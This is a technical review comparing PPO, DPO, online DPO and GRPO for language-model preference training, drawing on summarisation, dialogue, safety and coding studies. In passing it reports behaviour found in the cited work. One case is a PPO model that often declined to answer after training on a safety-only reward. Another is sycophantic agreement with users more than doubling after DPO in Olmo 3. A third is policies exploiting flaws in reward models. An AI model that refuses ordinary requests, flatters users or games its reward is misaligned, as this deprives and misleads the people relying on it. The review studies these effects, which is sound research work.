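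Changing the judge can have a much larger effect on a win rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used three judges to assess the same Pythia 1B models. Its own method won 78.5% of the time according to GPT-4.1 Nano, 60.0% according to Skywork, a reward model that had also labelled the training data, and 43.7% according to Gemma 3. Skywork and Gemma 3 still ranked all five methods in the same order. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies, although the 2023 results show that the order can also change when two methods are close.

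A reward model and a language-model judge can also rank the methods differently. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models in *REBEL*, DPO's summaries scored slightly higher than PPO's on the reward model (2.40 against 2.37), but PPO had a much higher win rate with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO had trained against that reward model and DPO hadn't, so this is the opposite of what usually happens when a policy exploits its own reward model.

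The effect of sampling temperature remains largely untested in the later work. *REBEL* sampled at 0.1 and *Back to Basics* at 0, both close to the temperature at which PPO did best in 2023. Neither comparison shows whether better-tuned PPO still loses so much quality at higher temperatures.

### What the table supports

In the rows where one study compared both methods using the same judge, DPO leads by four points in the 2023 comparison, and PPO leads by 9 and 14 points in *REBEL*. The *Back to Basics* result is a tie, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test posts. *REBEL* used only 600 posts, but it averaged three training runs, and its gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs.

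These results suggest that well-implemented PPO can match or beat DPO on TL;DR with models of up to about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They don't show that PPO would beat an equally well-tuned DPO, because none of these studies reports tuning both methods equally thoroughly.

They also don't show that PPO's lead comes from the reward model. PPO trained on summaries it generated for about 117,000 posts, whereas DPO trained only on the recorded comparisons. *REBEL* also tested iterative DPO, which trained on newly generated summaries labelled by the reward model. Its win rate was 47.2% with the smallest model and 63.1% with the middle one, between those of ordinary DPO and PPO in both cases.

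## What did comparisons on dialogue find?

PPO did better than ordinary DPO in most dialogue tests, by margins ranging from a tenth of a point on a broad set of benchmarks to 44 points on a safety test. DPO came much closer when it trained on fresh samples, and in two studies from 2025 this version did about as well as reinforcement learning or better.

Many of these tests use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Each comparison is a conversation with an AI assistant that ends in two alternative replies, one of which a person preferred.

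### A stand-in for PPO

The paper that introduced DPO also tested it on dialogue, but had no working PPO model to compare it with. An unidentified language model had written the replies in HH-RLHF, so the researchers first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the replies that people preferred to get a reference policy. They then trained it with DPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred replies. DPO was the only method that improved on those replies without heavy computation for every answer.

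The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model that others had trained on HH-RLHF, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the original Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling from the fine-tuned model as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did at least as well.

Best-of-128 can't change the model's behaviour as much as PPO can. It can make a reply at most 128 times as likely as before, and its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is at most 3.9. In *REBEL*'s summarisation experiments, PPO's divergence was between 27 and 30. PPO can therefore learn to write replies that would hardly ever appear among 128 samples. The 2023 test shows that DPO can match a reward model used as a filter, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

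### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

Xu and colleagues, who also argued on theoretical grounds that DPO is riskier, made the missing comparison in 2024 by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF with both methods. They also tested iterative DPO with labels from a learned reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge which model's reply was more helpful on 100 test prompts, showing it each pair in both orders and counting the pair as a tie if the verdict changed. Four human raters also judged each pair.

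| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and ordinary DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO and ordinary DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO came out ahead each time, but 100 prompts is a small sample. When GPT-4 compared PPO with ordinary DPO, it preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The human verdicts suggest that PPO's lead isn't just a quirk of how GPT-4 judges, but they can't correct for an unlucky choice of prompts.

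PPO and DPO performed almost equally when GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. PPO won 57 comparisons and lost 22, while DPO won 55 and lost 24.

A larger difference appeared when Xu and colleagues scored the replies with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which they hadn't used in training. The average score was 0.532 for the fine-tuned model, 0.611 after DPO, 0.678 after iterative DPO and 0.718 after PPO. DPO thus achieved 42% of PPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model, and iterative DPO achieved 78%. The OpenAssistant model might share some biases with the reward model used to train the PPO policy, such as scoring long replies too highly, so this isn't a fully independent check.

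A different β would probably not have closed the gap. Values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave DPO scores between 0.597 and 0.611. PPO was more sensitive to β, and its score fell from 0.718 at 0.1 to 0.629 at 0.2. Both methods did worse when trained only on a subset of the comparisons about helpfulness. PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's fell to 0.544, which was barely above the fine-tuned model's score.

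Xu and colleagues didn't tune DPO and PPO equally. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and reported the best result, with one learning rate and two passes through the data. They ran PPO for five passes and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation data. They don't describe choosing a DPO checkpoint this way.

### Safety and helpfulness

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined the labels into one preference, preferring the more helpful reply if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. After training, they scored the Llama 2 models' replies with the dataset's official evaluation models.

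In their main results, 99.5% of PPO's replies were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's. Helpfulness, measured relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset, was +1.69 for PPO and −2.86 for DPO. But PPO trained on all the comparisons, while DPO trained only on those that paired a safe reply with an unsafe one. The researchers' other runs allow a more closely matched comparison.

| Comparisons used | Extra fine-tuning on safe replies | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
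|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| All | Yes | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| All except pairs of unsafe replies | DPO only | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Only pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply | DPO only | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

The extra fine-tuning matters because the starting model was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and its replies were unlike those in SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning it on SafeRLHF's safe replies before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points and helpfulness by 2.6. The DPO paper took a similar step with HH-RLHF, so 71.8% is a fairer result for DPO than 55.4%. PPO was already safe without this fine-tuning, which raised its helpfulness by 2.8, about as much as DPO's. Even with the better starting model, PPO led DPO by 28 points on safety when both methods used all the comparisons.

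When trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply, DPO did better than PPO on both measures. These pairs don't show which of two safe replies is more helpful. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned to score only safety, and they observed that the PPO model often declined to answer. Removing the pairs of safe replies lowered helpfulness by 13.9 points for PPO and 5.3 for DPO. PPO's larger drop is what we would expect from the argument about error amplification, since PPO optimized a flawed reward further than DPO did. However, the PPO runs on reduced data appear to have started from the model without the extra fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't perfect.

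Between the first and fourth rounds of iterative DPO, the policy's safety rate rose from 86.7% to 99.9%, but its helpfulness stayed at about −3. The reward model that labelled the policy's replies had evidently learned enough to make it safe. PPO made the policy both safe and more helpful, although a difference in training data may explain some of PPO's advantage in helpfulness.

### Which PPO settings mattered?

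Xu and colleagues identify three improvements to PPO:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in each batch, so that the size of an update depends less on the scale of the reward.
- **A larger batch** of 512 responses, instead of 64, makes each update less noisy.
- **A moving reference policy** slowly follows the model in training, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the model so tightly to its starting point.

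On HH-RLHF, these changes together raised PPO's OpenAssistant score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and most of the gain came from advantage normalisation. Basic PPO already scored well above DPO's 0.611, so the changes can't explain PPO's lead on dialogue. The moving reference policy also means that PPO no longer optimises quite the same objective as DPO, but it added only 0.002 to the score.

The settings mattered much more in coding tests, where the reward came from running programs on test cases and reward-model error was nearly absent. After supervised fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, when given five attempts. This fell to 18.0% with basic PPO and to 34.2% with iterative DPO, which used the same test cases to label new programs, but rose to 44.4% with PPO using all three improvements. On the harder CodeContests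 problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none. DPO could not benefit here from avoiding a reward model's errors, so its poor results must have another cause. One possibility is that iterative DPO often had to use a stored solution as the preferred program because the model had failed to write a correct one.

### A broader test of an assistant

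In 2024, the Tülu 2.5 team compared DPO and PPO on 13-billion-parameter models, using five preference datasets and 11 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, but only 0.1 points higher after training on the HH-RLHF dataset. PPO did worse than DPO on truthfulness.

PPO's tiny average lead on HH-RLHF does not necessarily contradict the findings of Xu and colleagues, who used the same dataset, because an average over many skills can hide a real difference in one of them. If PPO scored eight points higher than DPO on one benchmark and the same on the other ten, its average lead would be only 0.7 points.

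Training on one kind of task often has little effect on others. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using the same code for every method. One method was a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is related to PPO but has no critic. Instead, it compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 58.0% of the problems right with GRPO and 49.1% with DPO, and the best and worst of the five methods differed by 19.3 points. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the best and worst differed by only 0.47 points.

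Li also found that rankings can change with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy, was the worst of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters but beat DPO at 7 billion. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models, so the study doesn't show how GRPO's lead over DPO changes with size. Because rankings can change, results from Llama 2 may not hold for much larger models.

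The Tülu 2.5 team also tested whether a better reward model would help PPO. They raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the resulting policies didn't rise. If reward-model errors had been limiting PPO on these benchmarks, a gain of almost 19 points should have helped. But the new reward model may have corrected errors that weren't affecting the policy. Malik and colleagues later found a similar result.

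The choice of data also mattered. Among 14 preference datasets, the best results came from varied synthetic data with separate ratings for several aspects of each response. HH-RLHF isn't this kind of data, so both methods may have had little to gain from it.

### DPO and GRPO on a newer model

More recent comparisons often use GRPO in place of PPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with several versions of DPO, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that already follows instructions. It used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The same reward model scored the replies for every method, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt.

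The versions of DPO differed mainly in how often the copy of the model that wrote the replies received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the copy kept its original weights throughout. In semi-online DPO, it received the latest weights every five or ten training updates, and in online DPO, after every update.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following, with two different judges.

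| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every ten updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Both did much better than offline DPO. Every version of DPO, including the offline one, used labels from the separate reward model, so the table doesn't show how DPO performs without such a model.

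Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar pattern on mathematics problems, where software checked the final answers. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline DPO, 58.7% after online DPO and 58.1% after GRPO. In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO made models worse at coding despite nearly perfect feedback. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the model's weights far more often than is usual in iterative DPO. They also skipped any problem for which the model hadn't produced both a right and a wrong answer, so every pair consisted of the model's own attempts.

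The dialogue comparison was fairly well matched. All methods had the same starting model, prompts, reward model and number of GPUs. For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts. They adjusted for length because the reward model was biased towards long replies, which led replies to keep getting longer in the online runs. The methods still used different amounts of computation, since GRPO trains on every reply in a group and DPO on only two.

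DPO also needed careful tuning. Training often diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimiser setting, and refreshing the weights only every 100 updates was too unstable for dialogue. Online DPO on WildChat alone improved dialogue but lowered the model's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Giving both methods the same tuning budget

Some studies tune one method more than the other. For example, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) tried three values of β for PPO on summarisation but ran DPO with a software library's default settings.

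A comparison can also favour DPO because PPO training failed. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (2025), which used a language model's ratings of dialogue as the reward, DPO beat PPO in automatic scores and human rankings with both models tested. But PPO hardly changed the rating it was supposed to raise, while DPO raised it by about 0.5 on average. This points to a problem with PPO's optimisation, since a policy that exploited errors in the reward would have received higher ratings.

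*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared DPO and PPO on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It chose settings and checkpoints for both methods by the same measure, their win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at results on AlpacaEval, the final test.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, the largest attempt at equal tuning, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They gave each algorithm the same compute budget and tried 27 combinations of settings for each, using three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. All runs started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

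The table shows how often models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data beat the fine-tuned starting model. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and its baseline is an estimate of the expected reward.

| Method | Judge with 2 billion parameters | Judge with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 67% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 64% | 69% |
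| GRPO | 63% | 68% |
| PPO | 57% | 59% |

Online DPO beat PPO by ten points with either judge, the clearest result in DPO's favour on dialogue, but the study didn't include ordinary DPO. Two other reinforcement learning methods did about as well as online DPO, so PPO's low score doesn't reflect a general weakness of training against a reward model. The summarisation results in *Back to Basics* support the same conclusion.

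Spangher and colleagues used only 200 test prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of more than three percentage points. They estimate that the judge was right about 70% of the time. Random mistakes would tend to make the gap between methods look smaller than it is, but a consistent bias could create a gap.

An equal number of runs doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. The search varied one setting specific to each method, the temperature at which PPO sampled replies and the strength of DPO's pull towards the starting model. It didn't vary PPO's batch size, which had made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' coding tests. Both methods did best on dialogue at the lowest learning rate tried, so a lower one might have improved either.

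## Does PPO's lead come from the reward model or from fresh samples?

PPO's lead seems to come mainly from using a reward model and fresh samples together. The reward model helps much less when it scores only responses that the policy wrote before training, and fresh samples help little without a good way to judge them.

Most comparisons of PPO with DPO can't show whether PPO's lead comes from the reward model or from fresh samples, because the methods differ in three ways at once. PPO has a separate reward model, trains on responses the policy has just generated, and uses a different optimiser. Any of these differences could be the reason if PPO performs better.

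Online DPO helps separate the effects of the reward model and fresh samples. It keeps the DPO loss but trains on fresh responses that a reward model has ranked. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it therefore needs a reward model, unlike ordinary DPO, but doesn't need the critic that PPO uses.

| Training | Separate reward model | Fresh samples | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
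| Ordinary DPO | No | No | DPO loss |
| DPO on stored responses that a reward model has scored | Yes | No | DPO loss |
| DPO on new responses that the implicit reward has scored | No | Yes | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | DPO loss |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | PPO |

In *REBEL*'s summarisation tests, iterative DPO closed half of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and about two-thirds of it with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The rest could be due to the optimiser or to how often each method drew new samples, so these results give only a rough idea of how much the optimiser matters. In the dialogue tests by Spangher and colleagues, online DPO beat PPO, so PPO's optimiser has no consistent advantage.

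### The same comparisons, with and without new samples

Swamy and colleagues controlled for the optimiser by using the DPO loss throughout. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on the human summaries in TL;DR, then trained them with ordinary DPO on the dataset's human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one layer added. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. All the DPO runs used the same settings.

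GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human ones for 600 posts. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

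Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about six points at both model sizes, without any new human judgments. Both methods took the same number of steps, so more training doesn't explain the gap. With the smaller model, a second pass of ordinary DPO added only 2.5 points, while a pass of online DPO after ordinary DPO added 9.6.

Poor tuning is also an unlikely explanation. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning ordinary DPO, and its win rate with the smaller model was seven points higher than in *REBEL*, although the judges differed. In an earlier version of their paper, they also evaluated the policies without GPT-4o, measuring how well each one fitted the human comparisons and subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A round of online DPO still improved the result.

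The policy generated all the new summaries before the round of training began, so they were less fresh than PPO's. Switching to online DPO also changed the labels. Ordinary DPO learned from human choices between summaries from various models, while online DPO learned from pairs of the best and worst of 25 summaries, as ranked by a reward model. The experiment shows that a reward model and new samples together beat the original comparisons, but not how much each contributes.

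The gap is puzzling because the reward model was trained only on comparisons that DPO also used, and its network was almost identical to DPO's. Under the ideal conditions of Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorems, both methods would produce the same policy.

### Which explanations did they test?

Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that a model gains no new information from its own responses, because sampling them produces no new human judgments. With unlimited computing power, one could work out the best policy for the reward model without sampling. With limited computing power, though, samples might still make a good policy easier to find.

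PPO may also lead because DPO constrains the policy less on responses outside the training data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They note that Song and colleagues' HyPO adds the missing KL penalty and still lost to PPO on summarisation, while SimPO does well on several benchmarks without any reference policy. They also point out that their own online and offline runs used the same penalty. This last argument is weak, because the DPO loss applies the penalty only to responses in the training pairs. In online DPO, the policy generated those responses, so the same penalty should constrain it more effectively.

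Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues see no reason why the same loss should be easier to minimise on fresh samples than on an equal number of offline ones. Still, redundant information can sometimes speed up a search, as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. To test whether more samples would help in this way, Swamy and colleagues had the policy summarise additional posts, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

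That result suggests that PPO gained little in the earlier summarisation studies from being able to use posts without human comparisons. Redundant samples could still help, because their benefit may have levelled off before the researchers added more.

Swamy and colleagues also conclude that the gap doesn't arise because reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, they built a narrower dataset than the TL;DR comparisons, which include summaries from many models. The fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o chose the better one. Ordinary DPO then won 56.8% of the time, online DPO 58.8%, and ordinary DPO followed by online DPO 65.2%. Adding online DPO after ordinary DPO therefore still brought a large gain on narrow data.

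Online DPO's lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0 when ordinary DPO trained on the model's own summaries. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from training on other models' summaries. The comparison is confounded, though, because GPT-4o replaced the human labellers and also judged the results.

Finally, a reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues measured the likelihood that each assigned to people's choices in new comparisons. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.5 on this measure.

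| Model size | DPO's implicit reward | Implicit reward without a reference policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.610 |

These scores depend on how far apart the rewards are, as well as on which response gets the higher reward. The reward model's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which could have produced larger gaps.

A best-of-N test avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. Each type of reward was used to pick the best of up to 25 summaries written by the fine-tuned model or the DPO model. With enough summaries to choose from, the reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete because it leaves open why a reward model should generalise better than DPO's implicit reward when both start from the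 same network and learn from the same data.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. The comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good reward model but not enough to train a good policy directly. RLHF learns the reward model first and then searches only the policies that are optimal for a simple reward model. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple rule about good summaries.

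This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems, in which neither method favors simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if the reward model is limited to simple rewards and reinforcement learning works perfectly, then of all the policies that are optimal for a simple reward, RLHF finds the one that best fits the comparisons. DPO would do equally well if it were limited to the same policies, but the researchers see no obvious way to impose that limit without first learning a reward.

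On this view, fresh samples aren't valuable in themselves. They are a practical means of finding the policy that suits the judge.

To check whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy picked the best of the policy's summaries almost as well as one of equal size. A larger reward model also didn't pick better summaries from the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A larger policy did improve the results. But all the reward models learned from the same comparisons, so the amount of data, rather than the difficulty of the task, may have limited them. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did help in their over-optimisation experiments, which involved much stronger optimisation.

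If the explanation is right, online DPO's advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, such as the two-word summaries. On that task, ordinary DPO won 21.9% of the time, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. Low win rates can make a gain look smaller than it is, but even the odds of winning rose by only 8%, compared with 42% for the same step in the full-length test that also used GPT-4o's labels.

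In the other task, the reward was the ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human summary hidden from the model. A perfect reward model would need the information in that hidden summary, and a policy with the same information could copy the summary. Ordinary DPO scored 0.354. A further round of online DPO gave 0.352, and a second pass of ordinary DPO gave 0.358.

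Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the hidden summary will probably label new samples badly, and bad labels would cancel the benefit of fresh samples under almost any theory. There are so few reasonable two-word summaries that the stored comparisons may already include most of them.

The effect of dataset size is also hard to interpret. If DPO's problem is a shortage of comparisons, its disadvantage should eventually shrink as the data grow. In the earlier version of Swamy and colleagues' paper, online DPO led by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. That lead is larger than in the later version's main results. They suggest that even the full TL;DR dataset is far too small for the gap to start closing. That may be true, but then the constant gap provides little support for their explanation.

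Razin and colleagues also object that a DPO policy can judge well without being able to write well, so the difficulty of writing doesn't by itself explain why its implicit reward is less accurate. The evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation comes from a single dataset and small Pythia models, and they describe it only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

### The same samples in a different order

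In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of fresh samples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons, treated its preferences as ground truth, and used it to relabel four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

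The offline policy learned directly from these labels. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels, then compared the policy's fresh responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters, and offline and online training both used the IPO loss.

Online training gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate, on all four datasets. The researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training but only one combination for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

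They then saved every pair of responses from the online run, along with the preference model's labels. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them leaves the responses and labels unchanged, but the policy no longer trains on each response at about the time it would have generated it. On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than ordinary offline training, so the preference model's labels were not enough on their own.

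Mild shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped significantly when the order was too random. This fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who got most of the benefit of online DPO by refreshing the model's weights every ten updates.

The order of the pairs didn't always matter. Shuffled pairs worked almost as well as online training on Chatbot Arena, and about as well when Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. Order may therefore matter most for losses that, like DPO's, also lower the probability of the worse response. With larger policies, shuffled pairs came closer to online training on two of three tasks, but online training's lead over ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly.

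Tang and colleagues also tested whether better responses would help offline training. They took pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better responses than the starting model, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. Training offline on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, so the training responses apparently need to resemble what the policy already writes.

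The study also gives a reason to be cautious about using accuracy to explain the gap. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though their implicit rewards stayed slightly below 50% accuracy on the stored comparisons, while those of the offline policies reached 60% to 70%.

### When do fresh samples help?

Fresh samples should matter most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based on length. In one task, shorter responses were better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the model already produced often.

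They trained with PPO and varied how many responses the policy wrote before each set of updates. With larger batches, the later updates used responses from an older version of the policy. Small, fresh batches gave faster learning and better results when the best responses were short, but made little difference when the best responses were of average length. Reusing fresh responses several times did no harm, probably because PPO limits updates on outdated responses.

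Tajwar and colleagues also found that online DPO learned faster and reached better results than ordinary DPO or reinforcement learning when the best responses were rare. All the methods did about equally well when the best responses were common. They suggest that sampling supplies relevant responses, while the DPO loss quickly moves probability from the worse ones to the better ones. They add that online DPO won't always beat PPO.

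These tasks favour methods that use a reward model, because length is easy to learn. If the reward model misjudges the rare responses, sampling more of them could make the policy worse. Swamy and colleagues point out that such explanations assume that a reward model generalises better than a policy, which itself needs explaining.

### Can both explanations be right?

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential, while Swamy and colleagues consider the samples redundant in principle. They disagree partly because they focus on different stages of training. Learning a reward first may extract more from limited comparisons, as Swamy and colleagues argue, but the policy may still need fresh samples to use that reward.

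The shuffling test is evidence against a simpler judge being the whole explanation, since the shuffled pairs carried the same judge's labels and usually gave poor results. But Swamy and colleagues got a six-point gain from summaries that the policy wrote only once, before the round began, so some improvements do not require constant sampling.

Experiments that use a reward model in both arms also suggest that fresh samples matter. In the dialogue tests by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did much better than offline DPO, with the same reward model labelling the pairs for both. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on records of real conversations, similarly found that offline DPO with reward-model labels barely improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while online DPO improved it significantly. The online runs had eight responses per prompt to choose from and the offline runs only four,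 which may explain part of the difference.

Label quality also matters. In Lin and colleagues' test of iterative DPO, new samples helped more when a separate reward model labeled them than when the implicit reward did.

### Online DPO brings the reward model back

The usual remedy for ordinary DPO's weakness is to train on new responses, which have to be labeled. People are too slow and expensive to do this throughout training, so the remedy brings back a separate model to judge responses, which DPO had removed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists nine online or iterative methods of this kind. Some methods use a language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model, including the online DPO runs in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026).

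A language-model judge doesn't need to be trained on human comparisons, but it still only approximates what people want. The policy learns the judge's mistakes through the labels, and choosing the best and worst of many responses makes those mistakes larger. Suppose a labeller's errors vary as much as the true quality of the responses, and both are normally distributed. The better-scoring of two responses is then overrated by 0.4 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of 25 by 1.4.

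Online DPO can therefore over-optimise a learned judge much as PPO can. Tang and colleagues saw this with online IPO, whose win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The claim that DPO avoids a separate model's approximation error applies only when it trains directly on the original human comparisons.

One way to limit the damage is to include the reward model's uncertainty in the loss. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes an online DPO stage in which a reward model compares two fresh responses and estimates the probability that the first is better. The loss weights both possible orders by this probability, instead of naming one response the winner. If the estimate is 70%, the loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a firm label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the estimate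 was close to 50%. The report describes meaningful improvements in alignment after this stage, without a loss of reasoning ability.

### What do current recipes do?

Several developers who publish their methods now use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. The Tülu 3 recipe uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a fixed rule checks each response and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows the same three stages with openly licensed data.

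Olmo 2 also follows this order. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its developers tried five learning rates for DPO on the 7B and 13B models, then applied RLVR to the best versions, using mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. The 13B model went through two further rounds, one on each of two mathematics datasets. After DPO, the average score on ten benchmarks ranged from 40.6 for the 1B model to 68.8 for the 32B model. These scores don't show whether PPO with a learned reward would have done better at that stage, because every model received DPO.

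Olmo 3 keeps the three stages, but its DPO data depend less on the model's own responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how 125,000 of Olmo 3's comparisons use a simple rule called delta learning. Qwen3-32B writes the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected one, so nobody has to judge them. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

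The reinforcement learning stage that follows uses a wider range of rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that rewards rose for mathematics, instruction following and two measures of general quality but fluctuated for code, while the KL divergence grew gradually. These are training rewards, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting flaws in the rewards.

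In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's opinion instead of giving its own best answer, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. In delta learning, everything that distinguishes the larger model's responses counts as an improvement, so DPO can amplify an unwanted habit even without a reward model to exploit. When the researchers trained the fine-tuned model on each kind of data separately, the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than the delta-learning pairs.
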